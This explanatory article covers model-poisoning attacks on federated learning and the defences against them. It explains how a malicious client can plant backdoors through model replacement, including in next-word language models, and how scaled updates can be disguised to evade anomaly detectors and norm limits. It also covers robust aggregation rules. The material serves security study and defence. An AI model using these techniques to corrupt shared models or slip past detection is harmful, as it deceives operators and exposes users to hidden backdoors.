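# Model poisoning attacks in federated learning: lowering accuracy and preparing later exploits

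## What is federated learning, and where can a malicious client interfere?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their motivating examples were phone keyboards and photo apps, where the most useful training data is also what people least want to upload.

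Anyone who controls a participant can send the server a false change to the model, and the server has little to check it against. In model poisoning, an attacker deliberately sends such changes, either to make the shared model less accurate or to plant a flaw to exploit later.

### One round of training

The participants that hold data are the clients, and the shared model that the server maintains is the global model. Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, describe a typical round in five steps:

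1. The server selects some of the clients that are available. A phone might count as available only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each selected client downloads the current global model and a training program.
3. The client runs the program on its own data, which alters its copy of the model.
4. The client sends back an update, meaning the difference between the altered copy and the model it received. The server combines the updates by a formula called the aggregation rule.
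5. The server adds the combined update to the global model. The next round starts when the new version goes out to a new selection of clients.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. For this purpose a model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and $w_t$ stands for that list at the start of round $t$. A selected client $k$ splits its data into small batches and, for each batch $b$, nudges its copy $w$ of the parameters in the direction that reduces the error:

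$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions on the batch are. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data the client holds new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, and its update is $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server then computes

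$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the selected clients. The fractions $n_k/n$ add up to 1, so this amounts to a weighted average of the clients' models, which is how McMahan and colleagues write it. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of poisoning under realistic conditions, also multiply the combined update by a constant, the server's own learning rate. Plain FedAvg sets it to 1.

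Suppose a parameter equals 2.0 and three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples. Local training changes their copies to 2.4, 2.2 and 1.9, so their updates are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1. The mean update, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the new global value is 2.04. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter in a real model, which may have millions.

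The weight $n_k$ and the shared starting point both matter to an attacker. The server cannot count examples it never receives, so in the version that *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes, each client reports its own count along with its update. A malicious client can therefore lie about the count as well as the update. The starting point matters because McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a poor result when they had started from different random parameters, but a model better than either when they had started from the same ones. The server therefore has to send the current global model to every client it selects, including malicious ones.

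### Why the server cannot check an update

The server receives each update as a list of numbers, with no record of how the client produced it. To verify the update, the server would have to rerun the training on the client's data, which federated learning is designed to keep off the server. FedAvg itself does not force the client to run the program it downloaded. Avent and colleagues write that an attacker can ignore the prescribed loss function and training scheme and build an update that has exactly the effect they want.

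Special hardware can close part of this gap. Intel's OpenFL system can run local training inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of the processor that can prove which code it ran. The server checks this proof before accepting the update. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, so the enclave will still certify the result if the client feeds false examples into an unmodified training program. Avent and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that phones could also attest that training images came from their own cameras.

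The server could instead look for updates that differ from the rest. What makes this hard is that honest updates differ from one another as well. Statisticians call data IID, for independent and identically distributed, when every example comes from the same source independently of the others. If someone pooled all the clients' examples and dealt them out at random, each client's average loss would equal the overall loss in expectation, and honest updates would be noisy versions of the same thing. Client data is almost never like that. Avent and colleagues list several ways in which it can be non-IID:

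- The inputs differ, as when two people write the same words with a different slant.
- The labels differ in frequency. Kangaroos turn up in Australian photographs and in zoos, and some groups of users favour particular emoji.
- The same label covers different-looking things, such as parked cars with and without snow on them.
- The same input deserves different labels, because people would finish the same sentence differently.
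- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

Each of these makes honest updates differ more from one another. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that common language models contain parameters tied to individual words, which change only if the user typed the word. In a keyboard model, someone who writes about dialysis all day will therefore send an update with large entries where almost everyone else's has zeros. Avent and colleagues warn that a server that discards updates far from the median may be discarding those of such unusual users. Faulty labels and poor cameras also produce odd updates without an attacker.

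Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by dividing a standard dataset unevenly by label, so that one simulated client gets mostly cats and another mostly trucks. This reproduces only one item on the list above. In 2019 Avent and colleagues called the differences between real clients' datasets an important open question. A filter that handles the simulated differences may fail on real ones.

### What secure aggregation hides

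The word-specific parameters also create a privacy problem, because anyone who reads a single user's update can work out which words that user typed. Secure aggregation addresses this by using cryptography to reveal only the sum of the updates to the server.

Bonawitz and colleagues' simplest version uses masks that cancel. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 12, 30 and 25, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. A and B share 40, A and C share 73, and B and C share 15.

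- A sends 12 + 40 + 73 = 125, which wraps to 25.
- B sends 30 − 40 + 15 = 5.
- C sends 25 − 73 − 15 = −63, which wraps to 37.

Each of these numbers looks random to the server, but they add up to 67, the true total, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The full protocol also works when up to a third of the clients drop out midway. The remaining clients send the server their shares of the secrets used to generate the missing masks, and the server reconstructs those masks and removes them from the sum.

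Bonawitz and colleagues designed secure aggregation to protect clients from a prying server, and their analysis assumes that clients follow the protocol. If a client is malicious, secure aggregation hides its update too. Had C entered 50 instead of 25, the server would have obtained a total of 92 and been unable to tell which client had changed it. Secure aggregation therefore hides the individual updates that most filters need to compare. Avent and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that could let a client show that its hidden update stays within a size limit, but in 2019 they considered efficient versions an unsolved problem.

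### Many phones or a few institutions

Federated systems take two main forms. Cross-device systems train on consumer devices, while cross-silo systems join a handful of organisations. The attacker's position differs a good deal between the two. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues, except for cross-silo participation, which comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
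|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other consumer devices, up to 10 billion | Organisations, usually 2 to 100 |
| Participation | A small sample each round; a given client probably takes part once | All clients, every round |
| Identity | The server does not address clients individually | Each client has a name or identity |
| Reliability | 5% or more of the selected clients fail or drop out | Clients are almost always available |

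Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known cross-device case. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that one Japanese language model went through 3,000 rounds in 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 8.5 million different phones contributed, out of 35.5 million that were available at some point. Each phone computed its own update, and Google used secure aggregation to hide individual updates.

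Google has since changed the design. In the system that Daly and colleagues now use for Gboard, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them, and secure hardware on the server side does all the training. Daly and colleagues present the redesign as a gain for privacy and model quality. It also prevents model poisoning by clients, because phones no longer compute updates that an attacker could forge, although a hijacked phone could still upload false text. Models trained this way have so far had at most 10 million parameters. Systems whose clients do the training remain exposed to model poisoning.

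A current cross-silo example is the Cancer AI Alliance, formed by four American cancer centres: Dana-Farber, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Each centre keeps its own patient data. The alliance sends models to the data and combines the results, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024). The first eight projects draw on data from more than a million patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform*. Fred Hutch (2026) says its researchers are still testing whether the platform speeds up their work. If all four centres joined a training run, an intruder at one of them would control a quarter of the clients and take part in every round, whereas an intruder on one Gboard phone would have been unlikely to take part more than once.

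### Two ways to poison a model

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data and then lets normal training produce the update. In label flipping, a simple form of this attack with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker might relabel every example of class $l$ as class $9 - l$, so that images of a 3 carry the label 6. In model poisoning, the attacker crafts the update directly. They might reverse its sign, add noise to it, or multiply it until it outweighs the other clients' updates. Multiplying the update in this way is the idea behind model replacement.

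Data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning, because it also results in an altered update. But some malicious updates can't be produced by any training data. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data can make that gradient 50, but a client that writes its own update can submit 50 or any other number. Model poisoning is harder to set up, though, because the attacker has to break into the device's software, while a data poisoning attacker can sometimes just influence what the device records.

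Many attacks combine doctored training data with direct changes to the model update. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, classes these as hybrid. A typical hybrid attacker trains on doctored examples to teach the model the unwanted behaviour, then alters the resulting update to make it stronger or harder to detect.

### Two goals

An untargeted attack lowers the global model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attacker does not care which wrong answers the model gives. Security researchers call this an attack on availability because it degrades the service for legitimate users. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a plausible attacker is a rival company, which would be satisfied with lowering the accuracy of a competitor's product by a few percentage points.

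The second goal is to create a hidden weakness for later use. The main example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, while the model handles all other inputs normally. The feature that activates the backdoor is called the trigger. It can be artificial, such as a small pattern stamped on an image, or occur naturally, as in Avent and colleagues' example of a model that classifies all green cars as birds. This is an attack on integrity because the service keeps running and appears to work normally, but its output on certain inputs can't be trusted.

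Papers use these terms differently. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably, while Shejwalkar and colleagues reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or classes and treat backdoors separately. The goals can also overlap. A natural trigger, such as a green car, also activates the backdoor for innocent users who photograph one, and a backdoor whose trigger was present in every input would be an untargeted attack.

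### What the attacker knows and controls

How dangerous an attack appears in research depends heavily on what its designers assume the attacker knows. The least controversial assumption is that attackers can read the data on the clients they control. Whether they have the current global model depends on how they compromised the client. An attacker who only corrupts data may never see the model's parameters, while one who has broken into the client's software gets a copy whenever the server selects that client. Between selections, that attacker has to work from an old copy.

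Some published attacks make the stronger assumption that the attacker can see other clients' updates, which clients in an ordinary federated system do not receive. These attacks use the updates to calculate how much a false update can differ from them without standing out. A more realistic attacker trains honestly on the clients they control and treats the resulting updates as a sample of the rest, though the sample may be poor if the data is non-IID. Knowing the aggregation rule also helps, because an attacker who knows how the server filters updates can design updates that pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues note that some attacks assume a rule when the attacker does not know the real one.

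The attack also depends on the share of clients that the attacker controls, through hijacked devices or fake accounts. If the attacker controls one phone in 10,000, roughly the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, a Gboard-sized round of 6,500 randomly chosen phones would include 0.65 malicious ones on average. A little under half of all rounds would include at least one. With one phone in 100, the average would be 65 per round, and those 65 could coordinate their updates. All of this assumes that the server is honest, because an attacker who controls the server can alter the global model directly, without needing any clients.

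### Measuring the damage

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model gets right. Researchers measure the effect of an untargeted attack by training the model twice, with and without the malicious clients, and comparing the two accuracies. If the clean model labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and the attacked one 8,400, the attack has lowered main-task accuracy by 6 percentage points, from 90% to 84%.

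The attack success rate measures how well a backdoor works. It is the share of backdoor test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If a poisoned model classifies 450 of 500 pictures of green cars as birds, the attack success rate is 90%. A good backdoor combines a high success rate with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. The same model might still score 89.8% on ordinary test images, against 90% for the clean model. The clean model's error rate on the backdoor inputs provides a baseline. If it already classifies 5 of the 500 cars as birds, ordinary error accounts for 1 percentage point of the 90%.

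Both numbers are easier for a researcher to measure than for the operator of a real system. The operator has no copy of the model trained without the attack to compare with, and may assume that 84% accuracy is the best the data allows. Computing an attack success rate requires the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

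## How can one client outweigh all the others in the average?

The server multiplies each client's update by that client's share of the examples, so a client with 1% of the examples gets a weight of 0.01. The client can cancel out that weight by making its update a hundred times larger, because FedAvg doesn't limit the size of updates.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a whole family of aggregation rules has this weakness. They studied distributed training in which some machines are Byzantine, an engineering term for a component that may send anything at all, whether through a fault or through malice. An aggregation rule is linear if it multiplies each update by a fixed, non-zero weight and adds up the results. With $K$ clients, the combined update is

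$$F = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \Delta_k$$

In FedAvg, $\lambda_k$ is the client's share of the examples. Suppose client $K$ is malicious and wants the combined update to equal some list of numbers $U$. It sends

$$\Delta_K = \frac{1}{\lambda_K}\left(U - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \lambda_k \Delta_k\right)$$

The server multiplies this by $\lambda_K$, which leaves $U$ minus the honest clients' contributions. It then adds those contributions, and they cancel, so $F = U$. The proof holds for any $U$, so a single client can move the model anywhere it likes, or keep moving it so that training never converges.

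The three clients in the earlier FedAvg example had weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and sent updates of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1. Suppose an attacker controls the first client and wants the combined update to be +1. The other two clients contribute 0.06 − 0.06 = 0, so the attacker sends +10, which the weight of 0.1 reduces to +1. The global value then rises from 2.0 to 3.0, although the first client holds only a tenth of the data.

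Choosing different weights doesn't help, because an attacker with a smaller weight can send a larger update. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server could give the attacker a weight of zero, but only if it knew which client to exclude. They concluded that a safe rule can't be linear and proposed one called Krum, which picks a single update that lies close to its neighbours. Their proof that linear rules are unsafe unrealistically assumes that the attacker knows the honest updates and can therefore cancel them exactly.

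### Model replacement

In practice the attacker can do almost as well without that knowledge. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used much the same arithmetic to replace the global model with a backdoored one that the attacker had trained, a method they called model replacement.

They write the server's step as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_k$$

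The symbols differ from those in the FedAvg formula. Here $n$ is the total number of clients, $m$ is the number selected in the round, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. All clients have equal weight. If $\eta = n/m$, the fraction in front of the sum becomes $1/m$, so the server takes a plain mean of the selected clients' updates.

Let $x$ be the attacker's model and let client $m$ be the malicious one. Setting $w_{t+1} = x$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

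$$\Delta_m = \frac{n}{\eta}(x - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \Delta_k$$

The attacker can compute the first term, because the server sent it $w_t$ and it trained $x$ itself. It can't compute the sum of the honest updates. Late in training, however, the global model has already learned what the clients have in common. What remains in the honest updates mostly reflects quirks of individual datasets, which pull in different directions and roughly cancel. The attacker therefore treats the sum as zero:

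$$\Delta_m \approx \frac{n}{\eta}(x - w_t)$$

In other words, the attacker works out the change it wants and multiplies it by $n/\eta$.

Suppose 100 clients train a model with one parameter and $\eta = 1$. The global value is 0.50 and the attacker wants 0.80, a change of 0.30. If it sent 0.30, the server would divide by 100 and the global value would rise only to 0.503, which honest clients could soon undo. So it sends 0.30 × 100 = 30. If the honest updates in that round add up to 0.1, the new value is 0.50 + 30.1/100 = 0.801, which misses the target by 0.001 because the attacker ignored the honest clients.

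The server can counter this by limiting the size of each update. Suppose it shrinks any update larger than 0.02 to 0.02. The attacker's update of 30 becomes 0.02, and the global value moves by 0.02/100 = 0.0002. At that rate, the attacker would have to take part in 1,500 rounds to reach 0.80, even if no honest client's update moved the value the other way.

An attacker who doesn't know $n/\eta$ can find a good multiplier by trial. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising it each round and testing how well the backdoor works in the next global model. If the system weights clients by their number of examples, the attacker can also overstate its count, because each client reports its own. Suppose a round has ten clients with 100 examples each, and the server's learning rate is 1. With an honest count, the attacker has a weight of 0.1 and needs a multiplier of 10. If it claims 9,100 examples,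 its weight rises to 0.91 and a multiplier of 1.1 is enough. A server that limits the size of updates therefore also has to cap or ignore the reported counts.

### Tests on photographs and Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. The first was classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided unevenly among 100 simulated clients. The server selected 10 clients per round. The second was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with 83,293 clients and 100 selected per round.

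Their backdoors mostly had natural triggers. One made the model classify cars with a racing stripe as birds, and another made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker mixed backdoor examples with correctly labelled ones in every training batch, so that its model learned the backdoor without forgetting the main task. It then multiplied the resulting update and sent it.

In the single-shot version, the server selected the attacker once, and the next global model gave the attacker's answer on 100% of the backdoor inputs. In another test, the attacker put ten sentence backdoors into a single update. The global model then gave the attacker's answer at least 90% of the time for each backdoor, while its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

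In the repeated version, the attacker controlled a fixed share of all clients and took part whenever the server selected one of them. The group averaged the attack's success rate over 100 rounds and compared it with that of ordinary data poisoning, which omits the multiplication. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client in 100 using model replacement did as well as 20 using data poisoning. On Reddit, 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, were enough for an average success rate of 50%. Ordinary accuracy on this task is only about 20%, so the model completed the attacker's sentences more reliably than it predicted other people's words.

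If each round samples 100 of the 83,293 clients, one of the attacker's eight would be chosen about once every 104 rounds. The attacker could therefore expect to take part roughly once during the whole measurement. We would expect an average of 50% if a single update was usually enough to implant the backdoor and the backdoor then persisted.

It is less clear how much model replacement improves on data poisoning on Reddit, because the paper gives two figures for the data-poisoning baseline. The introduction gives 400 malicious clients, or about 0.5%, while the results section gives 2.5%, or roughly 2,080 clients. An earlier draft gives 4,000, and the abstract of the conference version, published under the same title (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020), gives no count. The 2.5% figure is probably the better guide because it accompanies the plotted results. By that figure, data poisoning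 needs about 250 times as many malicious clients as model replacement, compared with 50 times by the introduction's figure. Model replacement needs far fewer clients either way, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

Data poisoning did worst when the trigger was an artificial pattern of pixels, meant to make the model classify any image as a bird. Its success rate stayed at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Model replacement succeeded, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to keep its model from classifying nearly everything as a bird, and few phone owners have that many labelled photographs. An attacker without enough ordinary data will produce a poor replacement model, which the server will then distribute to everyone.

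The timing of the attack also affected how long the backdoor lasted. The group followed the "delicious" backdoor through a long training run and found that it soon disappeared when the attacker inserted it in the early rounds. At that stage the honest updates are large and mostly agree, so they don't cancel, and they overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor. Backdoors inserted after about 1,000 rounds, as the model was converging, tended to last. An attacker can't choose when the server selects its client, but an attacker with several clients can wait for a late round before using any of them.

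The multiplier doesn't have to be exact. In a test where full replacement required a factor of 100, smaller factors still gave high attack success rates, and larger ones did not ruin main-task accuracy. An attacker can therefore send a smaller update, which is harder to spot.

### Hiding the multiplied update

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the attacker has little need to disguise its own. A server that can see individual updates has a better chance of catching the attack. In the one-parameter example, an update of 30 would stand out among honest updates of a few hundredths.

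Bagdasaryan and colleagues responded with a method they called constrain-and-scale. The attacker adds a penalty for looking abnormal to the usual training loss:

$$\ell = \alpha \, \ell_{\text{class}} + (1 - \alpha) \, \ell_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term, $\ell_{\text{class}}$, measures error on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The second, $\ell_{\text{ano}}$, measures how suspicious the model would look to the server's detector. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The closer $\alpha$ is to 1, the stronger the backdoor and the higher the risk of detection. The attacker starts from the current global model, trains on the combined loss until the backdoor works well enough, and only then multiplies the update.

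The penalty can be anything the attacker can calculate. If the server checks the angle between each submitted model and the previous global model, and rejects those that point in an unusual direction, the attacker can use one minus the cosine of that angle, since the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. In the group's test against this check, constrain-and-scale had a higher attack success rate than simply choosing a smaller multiplier, while keeping the model's direction close to that of the old one. The method requires the attacker to know how the detector works. Security researchers usually assume attackers have this knowledge, because they think a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, but a real attacker may have to guess.

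If the detector looks only at the size of updates, a simpler method is enough. The size, or norm, of an update is its length when one treats the list of changes as a single arrow:

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \cdots}$$

The attacker trains the backdoored model normally, then multiplies the update by $S / \lVert x - w_t \rVert$ so that its length equals the limit $S$. This method is called train-and-scale. An attacker with several clients in the same round can also divide the work among them. In one test, five malicious clients out of 100 sent updates whose lengths looked normal, and together they achieved a 50% attack success rate.

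A server might keep its limit on update length secret. The attacker could still estimate it by sending larger and larger updates from one client until the server bans that client. The attacker could also train several honest models, measure the lengths of their updates, and assume that the limit is near the top of that range, because a much lower limit would interfere with honest clients.

Another possible check, rejecting any submitted model that has low accuracy on ordinary inputs, fails on non-IID data because it also rejects honest models. After the global model had reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the group ran 100 more rounds, in which 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one honest model that scored only 10%.

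The group also tried replacing the average with the median of each parameter. This made it much harder for one extreme value to dominate, but it lowered the Reddit model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Krum, another replacement, did worse because if an attacker submitted a backdoored model close to the current global model, there was a good chance the server would adopt it whole.

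Some backdoors were much easier to hide than others. With a multiplier of 80, the update that taught the model to say "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" had a length of 53.3. The original change was therefore only 0.67 long, and the multiplication accounts for nearly all of the suspicious size. The length also depended on how common the words were:

| Last word of the trigger | Attacker's word | Length of the update |
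|---|---|---|
| is | palatable | 89.5 |
| is | delicious | 53.3 |
| looks | delicious | 45.7 |
| is | amazing | 37.3 |
| tastes | delicious | 26.7 |

Attackers do best with a trigger that few people type and an answer that the model already uses often. A rare trigger also helps because honest clients seldom send updates that correct it. Later researchers extended this idea to edge-case backdoors, which target unusual inputs and can succeed even when the server limits the length of updates.

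### Limiting the length of every update

Norm bounding applies the 0.02 limit from the one-parameter example to a whole model. The server picks a maximum length $M$ and shrinks any longer update to fit, keeping its direction:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

The combined rule is no longer linear in what the clients send, so Blanchard's proof does not apply. If the server takes a plain mean of $m$ clients' updates, one attacker can move the model by at most $M/m$ per round. Several attackers can still combine their moves.

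Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this defence together with random noise that the server added to the average. The combination comes from differential privacy, which protects people's data by limiting how much any one person can affect the result and using noise to obscure the remaining effect. With 1,000 Reddit clients in a round, 50 of them malicious, some sentence backdoors still worked very well. Five of the ten sentences were left out of the test that varied the noise, because their backdoored models exceeded the limit of 15. The group concluded that the defence was only partial and had a serious drawback, because the tighter limits and stronger noise that stopped the attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

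Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* Three of the four worked at Google, including McMahan, who had introduced federated averaging. They objected that no honest client in the earlier experiments held examples that contradicted the backdoor. If an attacker wants the model to classify certain green cars as birds, some honest users may well have correctly labeled photographs of those cars, and their updates will work against the attack.

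The experiments used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits labeled by writer. Treating each writer as a client gave 3,383 clients with about 100 digits each and natural differences in handwriting. The server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 particular people, about 300 images in all, as 1s, while still classifying other people's 7s correctly.

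The attacker in this study knew the limit $M$ on the length of an update. Under FedAvg with 30 clients of equal weight, the multiplier is 30. The attacker therefore trained its model in stages, and whenever the change grew longer than $M/30$, it shrank the change back to that length before continuing. It then multiplied the final change by 30, which kept the update within $M$. This usually makes a better attack than training freely and letting the server shrink the update afterwards, because the attacker optimizes the backdoor within the limit.

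With 3.3% of clients malicious, the attacker had one client in every round. Sun and colleagues tried limits of 3, 5 and 10 on the length of each update. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even a limit of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. That limit largely stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 alone did not stop it, but adding a small amount of noise weakened the attack further with little loss of accuracy. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, while a figure label gives it as the standard deviation. The noise would be about six times larger under the first reading, so anyone copying the experiment would have to check the code.

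Attackers also did worse when they were rarer or targeted more writers. When 0.33% of clients were malicious, they took part in only one round in ten, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the backdoor weakened once the malicious share fell below 1%, even without a defence. It also weakened when the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50. More kinds of handwriting are harder to fit into the model without damaging the main task, and more honest examples conflict with the attacker's.

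The two groups reached opposite verdicts on similar defences, but their tests differed in several ways:

| | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting the next word | Reading handwritten digits |
| Clients per round | 1,000 | 30 |
| Malicious clients per round | 50 (5%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Limit on length | 15 when varying the noise | 3, 5 and 10 |
| Honest examples against the backdoor | None | Yes |
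| Result | Some backdoors survive unless accuracy suffers | A limit of 3 stops the backdoor at little cost |

The limits of 15 and 3 aren't directly comparable, because the length of an update depends on the model and its training. The number of honest examples of the targeted input probably matters more. Many people write 7s, but very few Reddit users write about pasta from Astoria, so an attacker who can choose the trigger will usually prefer a rare one. Sun's result is best read as encouraging for common inputs.

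Sun and colleagues tested 3.3% and 0.33% malicious clients and do not report a share at which the limit of 3 fails, but it can be roughly estimated from their numbers. Under a limit of 5, one attacker could move the model by 5/30 = 0.17 per round, which was enough for the backdoor to survive. Under a limit of 3, one attacker could move it by 0.10 and two by 0.20. If two coordinated attackers are as effective as one attacker sending the same total, the defence should fail by the time attackers make up two of the 30 clients in each round, or about 6.7% of all clients (226 of the 3,383 writers). That would fit the 5% at which Bagdasaryan's group saw some backdoors survive, though on a different task. Few attackers could hijack that share of a large phone network, but in a cross-silo system of ten hospitals, one compromised hospital is already 10% of the clients.

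Sun and colleagues did not present norm bounding as a complete defence. They gave no general method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise, and they noted that an attacker might find a more effective update within the limit than theirs, especially by planning over several rounds. Norm bounding is also harder to use with secure aggregation, because a server that can't see individual updates can't shrink them and would have to rely on cryptographic proofs of their size.

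### Does multiplying the update still pay?

Later experiments suggest that scaling is less useful to an attacker than it seemed in 2018. In *Curse or Redemption?*, a study of how differences between clients' data affect backdoors, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) multiplied the weights of malicious models by 5 and by 10. The attack success rate rose only slightly, while main-task accuracy fell.

The number of attackers may be part of the explanation. In this group's standard set-up, half the clients in each round were malicious, so the attack hardly needed scaling to survive averaging. Scaling can also overshoot when several attackers do it at once. In the one-parameter example, a second attacker who also sent 30 would push the global value to 1.10, well past the intended 0.80. If 10 of 20 clients each multiply the same change by 10, the mean moves five times as far as they wanted. Zawad's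 result is therefore weak evidence about the case that model replacement was designed for, in which one client has to outweigh many honest ones.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, advise that a practical attacker should never scale its weights. They report that scaling can significantly reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which would alert the operator, but they give no figure for the loss where they make this argument. They also question whether secure aggregation will hide the enlarged update, because five of the nine industrial platforms they reviewed do not offer it. A server running one of those five could measure the length of each update.

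By contrast, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of less than 1% after planting ten backdoors at once. The quality of the attacker's model may explain the difference, because after a successful replacement the global model is essentially the attacker's model and has the same accuracy. An attacker who has plenty of representative data and attacks late in training can keep the loss small. The drop will probably be visible if the attacker has only a few hundred unusual examples or attacks while honest updates still agree with each other.

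An attacker who doesn't scale updates needs to take part again and again, and random selection makes this unlikely. If the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, the chance that it picks a given client five times running is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round, and the malicious clients, between 1% and 10% of the total, didn't scale their updates. Under these conditions, the attack labelled "Replace", after model replacement, was largely ineffective on a dataset of shopping records. Without scaling, this attack is closer to the 2018 data-poisoning baseline than to model replacement, and its weak result is consistent with the baseline's results.

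The attacker therefore has to choose between sending one conspicuous update and sending many modest ones, which it may never get the chance to do. Norm bounding removes the first option and is available to most operators. Seven of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues reviewed support differential privacy, which usually involves limiting the length of updates, though operators still have to switch it on. Only two of the nine list a defence designed specifically against poisoning.

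## How do attackers lower accuracy when the server filters updates?

With norm bounding, the server still averages every update it receives. If it can see individual updates, it can instead use a rule that ignores extreme values. Researchers have proposed many of these robust aggregation rules and usually test new attacks against three: Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

### Krum, median and trimmed mean

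Suppose $n$ clients send updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, and the server expects at most $f$ of the clients to be malicious. Krum compares whole updates and gives each one a score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server adopts only the update with the lowest score.

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. For parameter $j$, the median rule sorts the $n$ values and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if $n$ is even. The trimmed mean discards the $\beta$ largest and $\beta$ smallest values and averages what remains:

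$$F_j = \frac{1}{n - 2\beta} \sum_{i=\beta+1}^{n-\beta} \Delta_{(i),j}$$

where $\Delta_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. The server needs $\beta$ to be at least $f$, or some malicious values could survive the trimming however extreme they are.

Take five clients and a model with one parameter. Four honest clients send +0.10, +0.20, +0.25 and +0.40, and a malicious client sends −10. The plain average is −1.81. With $f = \beta = 1$, the robust rules give:

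- **Median:** the middle of the five values is 0.20.
- **Trimmed mean:** the server drops −10 and 0.40, and the remaining three values average 0.18.
- **Krum:** each update needs two neighbours. The update 0.20 has the lowest score, 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125, while −10 scores 206. The server adopts 0.20.

All three results are close to the honest mean of 0.24. The attacker can still shift the median slightly, to 0.20 by sending a low value or to 0.25 by sending a high one. This range widens with more malicious clients.

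Each rule has a proof that limits the damage as long as malicious clients remain a minority. But *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao et al., 2019) points out that the error bounds for the median and trimmed mean ignore constant factors. They treat an error of $1/\sqrt{N}$ the same as an error of $100/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples per client, so a rule can meet its guarantee and still produce a poor model.

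### Noise and reversed updates

The simplest attacks mostly fail against these rules. In a random noise attack, each malicious client draws every entry of its update from a normal distribution. In sign flipping, each malicious client computes an honest update $\Delta$ and sends $-\lambda\Delta$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number. A malicious client that reversed the honest mean in the five-client example would send −0.24. Its Krum score would be 0.31, about 25 times the lowest score, and the median would be the same as when the client sent −10.

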